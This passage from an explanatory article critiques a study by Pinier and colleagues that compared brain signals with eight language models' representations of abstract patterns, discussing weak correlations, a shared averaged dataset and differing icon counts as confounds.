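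The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25. None was statistically significant, because randomly shuffling the data produced correlations at least this high 12% to 20% of the time. Signals from the button press and from the rests between items had average correlations close to zero or slightly negative.

All eight models matched the eye-movement signals better than the other two kinds of signal, which Pinier and colleagues take as preliminary evidence of shared principles. But they compared every model with the same averaged brain data. A chance feature of those data could have raised all eight correlations, so the agreement between models is much weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be.

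The patterns also differ in ways that have little to do with reasoning. AAABAAAB contains two different icons, while ABCDEEDC contains five. Brains respond differently to repeated pictures, and models may respond differently to repeated words, so brains and models could show a similar structure even if neither had represented the rule. A larger set of patterns, all with the same number of different icons, would remove this difference.

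Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that giving people pictures but models words may have distorted the comparison. They also suggest that their significance test may have been too strict to detect a real correspondence. Even a strong correlation would show only that people and models group the patterns similarly, not how either gets from a pattern to an answer, and the researchers say that their method reveals little about mechanisms. The Transmitter's *Trading places* makes a similar point about neuroscience, where good predictions of brain activity can't fully replace an explanation of how the brain works.
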